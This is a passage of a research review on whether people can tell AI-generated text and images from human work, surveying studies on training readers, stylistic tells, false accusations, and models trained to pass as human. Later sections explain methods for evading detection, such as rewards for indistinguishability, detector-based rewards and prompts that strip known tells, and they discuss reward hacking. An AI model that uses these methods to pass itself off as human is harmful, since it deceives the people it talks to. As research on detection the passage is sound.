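Other results in the paper are consistent with the smaller figure. Analysts with no digital forensics experience gained 9.2 points, those with less than a year gained 5.4, and those with more than a year gained 2.0. These gains also average between 5 and 6 points.

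The problem doesn't affect the 0.36 rise in d′, which Kamali and colleagues calculated by averaging the two groups. On average, the analysts caught more fakes without wrongly flagging more real photographs, a better outcome than in the face studies by Rehman's and Chen's teams.

The lesson also changed how analysts explained their verdicts. Their early comments were often brief, such as "fingers" or "something looks off". After the lesson, more comments described a specific problem, such as a door that opened onto empty space. Analysts mentioned body parts less often and impossible objects more often, though only 11 of them left comments both before and after.

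The type of lesson seems to matter a lot. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel compared five short lessons on generated images. Three of them (a game, an explanation of background knowledge, and practice with feedback) didn't make people significantly better at catching fakes than a control group. Kamali and colleagues note that the most effective lesson in that study used example images to point out typical flaws. Feedback alone helped Czech readers but doesn't seem to be enough for images, perhaps because people who learn that an image is fake still may not know where to look.

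### How long the gains last and how far they carry

Researchers mostly tested people right after teaching them. Milička and colleagues held a single session, and neither the super-recognizers nor the analysts came back for a later test. Geissler and colleagues did test people again after two weeks, and found that none of the five lessons had made them worse at recognizing real images, either immediately or two weeks later. The super-recognizer study cites work by Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman in which the benefit of training on generated faces lasted at least 20 days. This shows that people remember what they learn, but a developer can replace a generator in not much longer than that.

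For text, Russell's readers provide good evidence that expertise can carry over to a new model, though reader 3 provides equally good evidence that it sometimes doesn't. There is much less evidence for images, because the people who learned from StyleGAN3's flaws took their test on StyleGAN3, and the analysts learned and took their test on the same few diffusion models. Even a new version of the same generator can make detection harder. Untrained super-recognizers had beaten chance on StyleGAN2 faces in earlier research, but they did not beat chance on StyleGAN3 faces.

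All of these studies used a fixed generator. Russell's last batch comes closest to an exception, because the researchers changed the model's instructions based on what readers had told them. But the model itself stayed the same, and the readers had no chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Where the tells in text come from

Practiced readers can easily recognize articles written by language models, even though the models learn from human writing. This seems largely due to how developers turn a model into an assistant. They first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of mostly human-written text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. They then train it on examples of requests and good replies, which is called instruction tuning, and usually on people's preferences as well.

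Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, compared the writing of models before and after this further training. They gave each model the first sentence of a passage and ran its continuation through two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. Pangram was the only detector to match the majority vote of Russell's readers. The figures below are for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, continuing human-written sentences.

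| Version of the model | Average probability of a human author, GPTZero | Average probability of a human author, Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | 30.3% | 17.1% |

Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with another model, Qwen3, and when the first sentence was also generated. They conclude that the detectors respond more to by-products of instruction tuning and to the surrounding text than to any feature shared by all machine writing.

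This doesn't prove that base models write just like people. Most of the AI text that worries schools and publishers comes from assistants, so developers have good reason to focus on it, and their detectors may not be equipped to catch other AI text. Xu and colleagues also tested only software. Human readers might notice that a base model's continuation wanders or contradicts itself.

Still, the result fits what is known about people. GPT-3, whose text crowdworkers could identify only by guessing in 2021, was a base model. The signs that Russell's readers relied on in 2025, such as stock words, lists of three and vaguely optimistic endings, are typical of assistants. Raters may well have encouraged some of them. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which found that people strongly favored answers with headings, lists and bold text. Raters' preferences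 could also explain the readability that misled Czech readers. Someone who rates one answer at a time has no reason to object to a list of three, but when such lists appear in millions of answers, readers can learn to recognize AI text by them.

The origin of these tells is the best reason to expect practice to keep working. As long as fraudsters and students use the same assistants as everyone else, people who edit AI text for a living will get practice at work on the style they need to recognize. A new model from the same company probably shares many of its predecessor's habits, which would explain why four of Russell's five readers recognized o1-pro without having seen it before.

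It also means the tells don't mark a limit on what models can do. Developers reward assistants for being helpful and pleasant to read, and until recently few had reason to reward them for sounding like a particular person on Reddit. When Wang and colleagues rewarded models for this, people could no longer pick out the real reply more often than chance.

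## 2023 to 2026: familiar tells fade and suspicion spreads

Outside experiments, readers, writers and developers react to the same tells at the same time. The stock words of AI assistants are the easiest tells to track, because researchers can count them in millions of scientific papers. The best-known ones became less common soon after researchers publicized them, while others kept spreading. Generated pictures also lost many of their obvious flaws, and people now often mistake real photographs for generated ones.

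### The rise and fall of "delve"

Kobak and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for words that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They found hundreds, most of them stylistic. They compared how often each word appeared with how often it would have appeared if earlier trends had continued. If a word would normally appear in 1% of abstracts but appears in 11%, something new must have put it into the other 10%, most likely a language model. The share of abstracts that a model has touched could be much higher, since a model can edit an abstract without adding that word. Kobak and colleagues estimated that models had touched at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. This minimum varied by field, country and journal, and reached 40% for some groups of papers.

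*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) tracks individual words across several scholarly databases. Between 2022 and 2024, use of "delve" rose by 1,360% and use of "underscore" by 1,062%, while use of the plainer "investigate" rose by 8.9%. The share of papers containing "delve" that also contained "underscore" grew from 1.3% in 2022 to 59.3% in 2024. Two words that became popular separately would be unlikely to overlap that much, so they probably had a common source.

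Yearly totals don't show a change in word use in the middle of 2024. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked words in abstracts on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers. "Delve" and "intricate" became less frequent after March and April 2024, when researchers identified them as signs of AI use. "Significant" and "additionally", which had attracted less attention, continued to become more frequent.

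Researchers were still using AI. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found an excess of words associated with language models in 89% of open-access biomedical papers by the end of 2025. This figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier 13.5%, because it covers whole papers, where a model can leave many more traces than in an abstract. But it shows that the overall signal stayed strong while its best-known parts faded. Software can still detect that signal by adding up small excesses across a large vocabulary, which a reader who learned in 2024 to look for "delve" can't do.

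Readers can look for newer signs instead. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) documents the rise of antithesis, the pairing of opposed ideas, in natural language processing papers. Russell's expert readers had already noticed a similar construction, "not only ... but also", in 2025.

### Three ways a tell can weaken

A word's value as a tell depends on how common it is in generated text compared with human text. If "delve" appeared in 20% of generated abstracts and 1% of human ones, an abstract containing it would be about 95% likely to be generated, assuming equal numbers of each.

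Authors who use a chatbot may learn that the word looks suspicious and delete it. If it then appears in only 4% of generated abstracts, the chance that an abstract containing it is generated falls to 80%. Developers may also train a new model that uses the word less. This could produce the same numbers, but it would affect everyone who uses the model, including people who never edit its output.

People may also pick up the word from what they read. If it comes to appear in 10% of human abstracts while staying at 20% in generated ones, an abstract containing it is only 67% likely to be generated. The word is then more common overall but weaker evidence that an abstract was generated. Writers who avoid the word for fear of an accusation make it stronger evidence, because it becomes rarer in human prose.

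Imitation can't explain why "delve" declined, since it would have made the word more common. Geng and Trotta favor the explanation that authors edited the word out, which fits the timing well. It would also explain why less publicized words kept rising, because nobody had told authors to remove them. But OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, only weeks after the publicity, and a new model with different habits could have produced a similar decline. Counts of published words can't separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by having older and newer models polish the same abstracts and counting the words in the unedited results.

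Slow changes are even harder to explain. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and finds that most measures of style were already changing gradually before language models became public. The passive voice, for example, fell from 179 to 95 instances per 10,000 tokens. A steady rise in a word like "additionally" might therefore have begun for reasons other than language models, though a fifteenfold jump in two years needs a new cause.

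### From a list of signs to a list of instructions

Volunteer editors at Wikipedia keep a public list of signs of AI writing, which helps them find generated articles. In early 2026, someone turned the list into instructions for chatbots to avoid those signs. Because this takes no retraining, a user can change how a model writes as soon as the editors describe a new habit, whereas a developer might take months to train the habit away.

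Any public list of tells has this weakness, and keeping the list private would prevent most readers from using it. Still, a list covers only the signs that people have noticed and written down. When Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer told o1-pro to avoid the signs their expert readers had named, four of the five readers still caught most of its articles, and one caught none. Someone who knows only the public list would probably perform more like the reader who caught none. After checking an article against the list and finding nothing, they may even become more confident that a human wrote it.

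### Writers who expect scrutiny

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) tested whether people write differently with AI when they expect someone to check. Twenty-one people, recruited through friends and social media, wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work. All could use a chatbot based on Anthropic's Claude. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyze their work, and the other nine did not. The notice contained no details about what the tool looked for and no threat of a penalty.

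Tabach then showed 251 other people pairs of pieces that argued the same side, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and asked which one a human had written. The judges didn't know that both writers could use a chatbot. In 1,999 comparisons, they chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time.

Tabach calculates that chance would almost never produce such a gap (p = 0.0002). However, the calculation treats all 1,999 judgments as independent, even though they concern only 41 pieces by 21 people. If the warned group happened to include two or three people with a livelier style, their pieces would sway many judgments in the same direction. Judges picked pieces from that group as human in 31% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the piece, a far wider spread than the 8-point gap between the groups.

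One of the warned writers never used the chatbot, and judges picked this person's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two pieces, the split shrinks to about 52% against 48%. Across the roughly 1,800 remaining comparisons, that gap would not be statistically significant by the usual standard (p of about 0.07), even if every judgment were independent.

It is also unclear what the judges were responding to. According to Tabach, several warned writers gave up on the chatbot and wrote the text themselves, while no unwarned writer did. The judges may therefore have correctly recognized human writing rather than been fooled by AI text that users had disguised. The sample is too small to distinguish these explanations or to rule out that the warning had no effect.

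### Newer images, lower scores

Tells in images have faded too. In CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026), an expert says that distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and other obvious flaws have largely disappeared. The accompanying quiz comes from Veriff, which sells identity verification and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but other evidence supports it.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared image generators of different ages. US adults identify images from early Midjourney models as AI-generated about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 54% of the time (Das, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*).

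Whether the drop reflects worse discernment depends on how often people call real photographs generated. If they did so 30% of the time in both cases, d′ fell from about 1.1 to 0.6. But if they had grown more trusting, and the rate had dropped from 30% to 16%, d′ wouldn't have changed. A real loss of discernment seems more likely, as there is little sign that people have become that much more trusting of images. Like any comparison across model generations, this one can't show how much of the loss comes from training on human judgments.

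Microsoft's online quiz gave a result between Epoch AI's two figures. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 287,000 judgments by 12,500 people who played in the first eight days of August 2024. Players were right 62% of the time. They caught 63% of the generated images, and the published totals imply that they wrongly flagged about 41% of the real ones. Those rates give a d′ of a little under 0.6.

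Some of the players' skill may have come from everyday exposure. They found images from DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion relatively easy to recognize, and Roca and colleagues assume that the public had become used to the polished, studio-like look of these popular generators. Developers commonly fine-tune image models on people's ratings of quality and beauty, so human preferences may be partly responsible for this look, as with the style of AI assistants. Players did worse than chance on faces from GANs, whose output looks more like amateur photography, and on real photographs in which software had replaced a single object.

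The quiz result isn't directly comparable with the others, so 71%, 62% and 54% don't establish a steady decline. Roca and colleagues deliberately mixed easy and difficult images and didn't balance them across generators, so they warn against using the results to rank the generators. Recognition of individual pictures ranged from 12.6% for the hardest to well above the average for the easiest. With different pictures, the same team could have reported almost any overall score for the same players. A change in accuracy is evidence of a change in generators or people only if the rest of the test stays the same.

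In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people to rate news fragments on a scale from certainly machine-written to certainly human. The fragments came from people and from six language models, including GPT-4o and three small open models. The average rating for each model fell between 0.44 and 0.55, close to the midpoint of 0.5, and the differences between models weren't significant. Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell generated news from human news.

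The evidence for this is weaker than one would expect from the reported 1,054 participants and 2,318 judgments. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgments followed the same proportions, only about 46 concerned human writing, enough to detect only a fairly large difference. The figures also conflict, because Loth and colleagues say each participant judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgments. All six models were at least a year old by the time the study appeared in 2026, so it also provides little evidence about newer ones.

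The same imbalance makes another of their findings hard to interpret. People who said they were familiar with fake news identified the source more accurately. But when 98% of the items are generated, someone who answers "machine" every time is right 98% of the time. Familiarity may have made people better judges or only more suspicious.

### Suspicion without better judgment

Everyday exposure to generated material may have made people better at telling it from real material, or only more willing to call things generated. Distinguishing between these explanations requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, but few tests outside the laboratory report both, and even fewer repeat the same test.

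*Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?* reports on a quiz that the survey company Conjointly ran in June 2023 and again in October 2024. Two larger tests, the Microsoft quiz and *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), date from about the same time. The latter covered photographs and generated images of many subjects. The d′ values below are calculated from the published rates.

| Test | Generated images caught | Real images wrongly flagged | d′ |
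|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing is not always believing*, 2023 | 56% | 33% | 0.6 |
| Conjointly, June 2023 | 56% | 43% | 0.3 |
| Roca and colleagues, August 2024 | 63% | 41% | 0.6 |
| Conjointly, October 2024 | 48% | 49% | 0.0 |

People answered "AI" just under half the time in both of Conjointly's rounds, so their criterion hardly moved. They flagged more real photographs in the second round, which alone would suggest growing suspicion, but they also caught fewer generated images, and their discernment fell to zero. The company used different pictures each time, and the generated ones in 2024 came from a newer generator, FLUX.1, so the change in results may well be due more to the pictures than to the people.

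The other two tests suggest the opposite pattern. Microsoft's players caught more generated images than the 2023 participants but also flagged more real ones, and their d′ was about the same, as a lower criterion would produce. However, about two-thirds of the images in Microsoft's quiz were generated, which may have encouraged players to answer "generated", and the two tests again used different pictures.

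None of this shows that everyday exposure has made people better at recognizing generated content, though it may have made them more confident that they can. Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* found that 42% of 301 US adults in September 2025 felt confident that they could tell real images from generated ones, up from 31% in June 2023. Respondents scored at chance on six real photographs and six images from a Google model. About 7% would have got at least 70% right if everyone had guessed, and 9% did.

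The evidence that people distrust real material is stronger than the evidence that this distrust is growing. The three most misjudged images in Microsoft's quiz were all real photographs from the US national archives. Only 12.6% of players recognized that a picture of American troops in Afghanistan was real. Its unusual light and apparently frozen helicopter blades gave it a look that people had come to associate with AI. In a quiz that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran and reported in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, large majorities mistook several human-made digital pictures for AI work. A cue that helps people recognize a popular generator's output can also lead them to accuse a photographer or artist whose work shares it.

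Such mistakes add up when most material is real. If 5% of the images in a feed were generated and users judged them as Microsoft's players did, only about one in 13 accusations would be right.

### Accusations against authors

Book reviews show how people voice suspicion without being asked to look for AI. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model scored each review for suspicion of AI authorship, and a second model and a human reader checked samples of the scores. The model flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4%, though two of them did not mention AI. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category.

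Some reviewers had good evidence, such as generated illustrations or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others cited only a general impression. Of the 36 genuine accusations, seven came with no evidence, eight relied mainly on style and seven on shallow content. One reviewer pointed to em dashes and "three point sentences", which are familiar tells of AI assistants but which human writers have also long used.

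At least two accusations, made in reviews from 2024 and 2025, were certainly false because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. As Dibia suggests, "AI-generated" seems to be turning into a general complaint about formulaic writing.

Dibia's figures imply that about 5% of the 640 critical reviews of books from 2023 or later alleged AI authorship, compared with about 1% of the 223 reviews of older books. Readers were therefore less likely to accuse books that could not have been AI-generated, but they could have ruled those books out by publication date, without being able to recognize generated prose. Some reviews of the older books may also have been written before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone would have thought to allege AI authorship, so 1% could understate how readily people accuse innocent authors today. Dibia collected all the reviews within about a week in early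 2026, so they can't show whether such accusations are becoming more common.

Suspicion is hard on the people who feel it as well as those they accuse. In Alex Russell's *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?* (2026), communication researcher Cindy Shen says that people once saved mental effort by believing what they saw, and that making skepticism the default puts the burden of a systemic problem on individuals. Platforms have also begun to act on their users' suspicions. More than a million people used LinkedIn's button for reporting low-quality AI content in its first month, and their reports reduced that content's reach by 40%. If these users make mistakes about as often as people do in experiments, humans wrote some of the posts that lost readers.

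## 2025 and 2026: generators trained on the cues people use

In 2025 and 2026, several research teams deliberately made generated material harder to tell from human work and measured the effect. Some only picked out the most convincing images. Others trained models to imitate people's writing, and a few rewarded models for passing as human. People asked to tell real material from generated material often did no better than chance, and sometimes did worse. But the strongest methods didn't always have the largest effect, and in some studies AI models did most of the judging.

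### Picking the best images by eye

The mildest kind of pressure is to select convincing images without changing the generator. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) made more than 3,000 images with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion and kept 450 that didn't look artificial at first glance. Visitors to a public website judged these images and 149 real photographs. Over the whole experiment, 50,444 people made 749,828 judgments. In the main phase, excluding images that almost everyone got right, participants correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real ones, a d′ of about 1.35.

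To find out how much the selection mattered, the researchers took 39 of the chosen images, ran each prompt again at least 11 times, and kept every result. Another 3,787 people took part. The chosen images fooled people more often than 408 of the 482 new ones (84%). For one Stable Diffusion prompt, people recognized the chosen image as AI-generated 37% of the time, compared with 42% to 83% for 12 new images.

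The benefit of selection seemed greatest for the most convincing images. When people had recognized a chosen image 30% to 50% of the time, they recognized new images from the same prompt 31 percentage points more often. When they had recognized it more than 80% of the time, the difference was 4 points. Part of this pattern is statistical, because an image can be in the hardest group by chance, having come out unusually well, and the next image from that prompt will then probably look worse. The averages for each generator are less affected by this. Selection lowered recognition by about 8 points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly.

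A forger can get a similar benefit with little effort by making several images and picking one with no visible flaw. If one in ten images from a prompt meets that standard, a forger who makes 12 has a 72% chance of getting at least one.

The researchers had picked images that looked real at a glance, so many of the remaining flaws took longer to notice. People recognized 72% of the generated images after seeing them for one second and 82% after 20 seconds. For one image, the share of people who recognized it rose from 27% to 70%. Extra time helped most with objects that couldn't work, such as a guitar with slack strings. Looking longer can therefore undo some of the effect of selection, although a forger could also spend longer choosing images.

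### Imitating people on social media

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated tweets on 11 divisive topics, such as abortion and Brexit, using both ordinary GPT-4o and a version fine-tuned on 2,000 human tweets about other topics. Crowdworkers correctly judged whether a tweet was human or generated 61.2% of the time when the generated tweets came from the ordinary model, and 53.9% when they came from the fine-tuned one.

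The second figure may not reflect any ability to tell human tweets from AI ones. People had written about 54% of the tweets, so someone who answered "human" every time would have scored about as well.

Some of the crowdworkers were also careless. Dawkins and colleagues discarded the answers of 94 of their 250 participants, who had mistaken an obvious chatbot message, such as one beginning "As an AI assistant", for a person's. Some of the remaining participants may also have been inattentive, but the researchers recruited and screened both groups in the same way, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

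Participants said they expected AI tweets to be formal, neutral, grammatical and generic, with too many emojis and hashtags. The table shows what happened to some of the features the researchers measured. Each number is the chance that a random generated tweet has more of the feature than a random human tweet, minus the chance that it has less, so 0 means the feature gives no clue.

| Feature | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
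|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |

Fine-tuning made emojis, which had been an excellent sign of AI writing, useless for detection. It also made hashtags misleading, because the fine-tuned model used fewer of them than people did. A reader who took hashtags as a sign of AI would have flagged human writing more often than the model's.

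Software also did worse, but not as badly. A detector trained on examples of each model's tweets was 99.9% accurate on the ordinary model and about 72% accurate on the fine-tuned one. Reaching 72% on an even mix of human and generated tweets requires a total variation distance of at least 0.43 between the two. So the fine-tuned model's tweets differed considerably from human ones, but mostly in ways that these readers didn't notice.

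### Imitating a single author

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested a narrower kind of imitation on more demanding readers. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of award-winning authors. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and sample passages. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works.

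The writers then served as expert judges alongside 516 college-educated general readers, but no writer judged their own work. Both groups compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose either the better written one or the one closer to the author's style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio of 1 means no preference. Because readers had only two options, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 8.16 therefore means odds of about 2.9 to 1, which is equivalent to choosing the AI passage 74% of the time. The table gives each odds ratio with its percentage in brackets.

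| Readers and question | Ordinary models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preferences on both questions. General readers already preferred the quality of the ordinary models' writing, and fine-tuning strengthened that preference. The two conditions weren't perfectly matched. The ordinary condition covered three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned condition covered only GPT-4o and 30 authors, with one passage for each. These differences probably don't explain much of the reversal, because it was so large.

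Among the ordinary models' passages, the experts tended to reject those that the detector Pangram rated as likely AI. Clichés accounted for 16.4% of this link between Pangram's ratings and the experts' judgments. After fine-tuning, they accounted for 1.3%, which was not significantly different from zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduced the artificial features of the writing rather than just hiding them. Pangram flagged 97% of the ordinary models' passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

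However, clichés were only a small part of what experts disliked. They also had little left to explain once Pangram had almost stopped flagging passages.

The experts chose the passage they thought better or closer in style. Nobody asked them which one a machine had written, and a reader can admire a passage while still suspecting that a machine wrote it. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a report in *The New Yorker* that accomplished novelists struggled to tell such imitations from human writing, but this report is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

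Both teams trained models to imitate people, but didn't reward them for fooling anyone. Imitation alone removed many tells, probably because fine-tuning on tweets or novels replaces an assistant's writing habits with those of the people who wrote the examples.

### Instructions that make a chatbot seem human

Well-chosen instructions can also make a chatbot more convincing. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The researchers analyzed 1,023 of these games, with 284 participants recruited from a university and an online platform.

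Interrogators chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, over the real person 36% of the time when its instructions gave it background information and told it to convince them it was human. When the instructions also told it to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, they chose it 73% of the time. Their 27% accuracy in the second case corresponds to a d′ of about −0.9, which suggests that some of the cues they relied on pointed them to the wrong participant.

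Jones and Bergen had picked this character after trying five sets of instructions and seven models, so the 73% is partly a result of selection. It doesn't mean that GPT-4.5 normally passes for human.

The interrogators' habits may have helped the model. They made small talk in 61% of games, for instance about the witness's day or job. They were right most often when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, but few tried it. Unlike someone reading a finished essay, an interrogator can look for signs of AI by asking new questions.

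### Turning transcripts into a reward

In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) turned transcripts of these games into a training signal. They first looked for features that separated the human witnesses from the AI ones. The interrogators' explanations were inconsistent and often wrong, so the researchers used GPT-5 instead. It read both conversations from each of 557 games, guessed which witness was human and gave three to five reasons. GPT-5 was right 64.8% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the interrogators. Software grouped its 2,735 reasons into 53 clusters, and a language model condensed these into 32 traits, such as brief, casual replies and small typos.

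GPT-5 then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on every trait. Hasan and colleagues used these ratings to fit a statistical model that predicted whether a witness was human. It was right 77.5% of the time with all 32 traits and 77.1% with the 16 that had the largest weights, so they kept only those. The score for a conversation is

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆ − 2.66

where each a is a rating and each w is the weight of that trait. Brevity has the largest weight, 1.37. Raising its rating from 3 to 5 adds about 2.75 to the score, which makes the odds that the witness is human about 16 times higher, according to the statistical model. Typos have a weight of 0.71 and lowercase writing 0.47.

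Some traits that GPT-5 had described as human lower a witness's score. Natural, idiomatic phrasing has a weight of −0.73, niche cultural references −0.50 and slang −0.22. One likely reason is that the AI witnesses in many games had instructions to use slang and play someone steeped in internet culture. Overlapping traits can also have odd weights, because a trait that mostly repeats another may end up correcting for it. The score therefore measures what separated people from those chatbots, and it may be a poor guide to how people write elsewhere.

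HAL also differs from the predictors used to select online profiles in 2023. Those predicted which texts people would believe, whereas HAL's weights depend on which witnesses were human. Training on HAL's score should therefore remove some real differences between AI and human text, as well as exploit readers' mistakes.

To train on the score, Hasan and colleagues had language models write 12,600 conversations between doctors and patients, seven for each of 1,800 invented patients. They paired conversations about the same patient and marked the one with the higher score as preferred. They trained seven open models on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. This method is usually used to train models on what people like, but here the preferred conversation was the one that scored higher for resemblance to people.

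Sixty-nine people then played a doctor talking to two AI patients and said which seemed more human. The patients were Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, before and after training, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A model received full credit if the participant was certain it seemed more human, and partial credit if the participant thought this was likely or called a tie.

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
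| Qwen2.5-14B after HAL training | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before HAL training | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.3% |

This is modest evidence that the training worked. The win rates combine results against different opponents, and the published totals imply that only 108 of the 326 comparisons were between the trained and untrained versions. With just over 200 comparisons for each model, each rate could easily be off by five points. More importantly, no real person took part as a patient, so the trained model may have seemed more human than other chatbots but still have been easy to tell from a human.

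Participants' explanations suggest that HAL targeted cues people use. Of the 55 who described how they decided, 22 mentioned brevity, 18 familiar AI markers such as the em dash, and 17 excessive politeness or formality.

### Rewarding replies that pass for a particular person's

HAL reduces human-likeness to 16 traits, whereas the indistinguishability reward that Wang and colleagues built for chatbot and Reddit conversations is based on any difference an automatic judge finds between a generated reply and the real one. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on replies that people had written. The model then wrote four replies for each conversation, and a much larger model compared each with the real reply on what it responded to, what its writer was trying to achieve and how it was written. Training made replies that scored above the average of the four more likely, and the others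 less likely.

The cap on the reward keeps training from favoring replies that score above 5 over those that score 5. Suppose the judge gives the four replies scores of 2, 4, 5 and 7 on its seven-point scale, where 4 is a toss-up. With the cap at 5, they receive rewards of 0.17, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.67, for an average of 0.5. Training encourages the last two equally and discourages the first. Without the cap, the reply that scored 7 would get a reward of 1, and its lead over the average would be five times that of the reply that scored 5. Training would then keep moving the model toward replies the judge rated as unusually human.

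Even with the cap, a reply that seems slightly more human than the real one gets a higher reward than one that seems equally human. This might help explain why people also preferred some of the generated replies.

Each of the 360 participants in the human test judged ten pairs of replies. Wang and colleagues excluded anyone who failed too many questions about what they had read. The table gives the full results as the share of judgments in which people chose the generated reply over the real one.

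| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 49% | 41% |
| Added reward for matching the real reply's content | 50% | 52% |
| Added reward for passing as the user | 57% | 50% |

Each figure has a margin of error of five or six points. In chatbot conversations, rewarding the model for passing as the user worked significantly better than both other methods. On Reddit, it worked significantly better than imitation alone, but not significantly better than rewarding similar content. Reddit threads were also harder to judge. Participants spent about 73 seconds on each one, compared with 51 on a chatbot conversation. Wang and colleagues treat the human results as support for broad trends only.

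They also warn that a model might learn to exploit the weaknesses of its automatic judge without becoming more humanlike. The human test partly answers this concern because people were fooled too, but people may share some of those weaknesses. In most of the comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which played no part in the training, identified the real reply at least as accurately as the majority vote of about six people.

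### Images people like and images that look real

*RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between rewarding what people like and rewarding what passes for real. It trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with different rewards. Two came from PickScore and HPS, reward models trained on people's choices between images. The third came from detectors, one for visible flaws such as greasy skin and another for invisible traces such as unusual noise. This reward was higher when the detectors rated an image as more likely to be real. A further score measured how well the image matched its description.

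To evaluate the generators, the researchers had GPT-5 compare generated images with real photographs of similar scenes and choose the more realistic one. The table also shows the average probability that each generator's images were real, as estimated by Effort, a detector not used in training.

| Reward | Wins against real photographs | Probability of being real, according to Effort |
|---|---|---|
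| None | 12.6% | 14.9% |
| HPS | 19.1% | 11.5% |
| PickScore | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| Detectors | 43.4% | 31.7% |

Training on human preferences made the images somewhat more convincing to GPT-5 but slightly easier for Effort to detect. Training on detectors made them more convincing to both. When Ye and colleagues also trained a language model to write more detailed descriptions for the generator, the resulting images won 50.2% of the comparisons. Effort still rated most images as probably fake, so some differences from real images remained.

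These win rates come from GPT-5's choices, and people might choose differently. But GPT-5 was separate from the detectors that supplied the reward, so the generator can't have succeeded only by exploiting those detectors' particular weaknesses.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why training with preference rewards leaves tells. The researchers trained another generator, Janus-Pro, with HPS. Its images drifted toward vivid, over-saturated colors and had flaws such as duplicated limbs. The researchers then collected 202 pairs of images, each with one visibly flawed image and one without visible flaws. HPS scored the image without visible flaws higher in only 53% of pairs, so training with it did almost nothing to discourage such flaws.

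Hong and colleagues then added a separate penalty for visible flaws. On a standard benchmark, the realism score rose from 0.45 to 0.58 while the beauty score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, so the two goals partly conflicted. Preference training was one cause of the flaws, but they also appeared when the reward depended only on whether an image contained the right objects, which shows that a reward that doesn't penalize a flaw can leave it in place.

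The effect of training on human preferences depends heavily on what raters are asked to prefer. Two other generators that Ye and colleagues tested, FLUX-Krea and SRPO, had also learned from human preferences or hand-picked images, but their developers had aimed for realism. They won 37.6% and 40.7% of comparisons with real photographs, close to the result for the detector reward. If raters choose the image that looks more like a photograph, training on their choices rewards a generator for making images that pass as real.

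### Why one reward leaves tells and the other removes them

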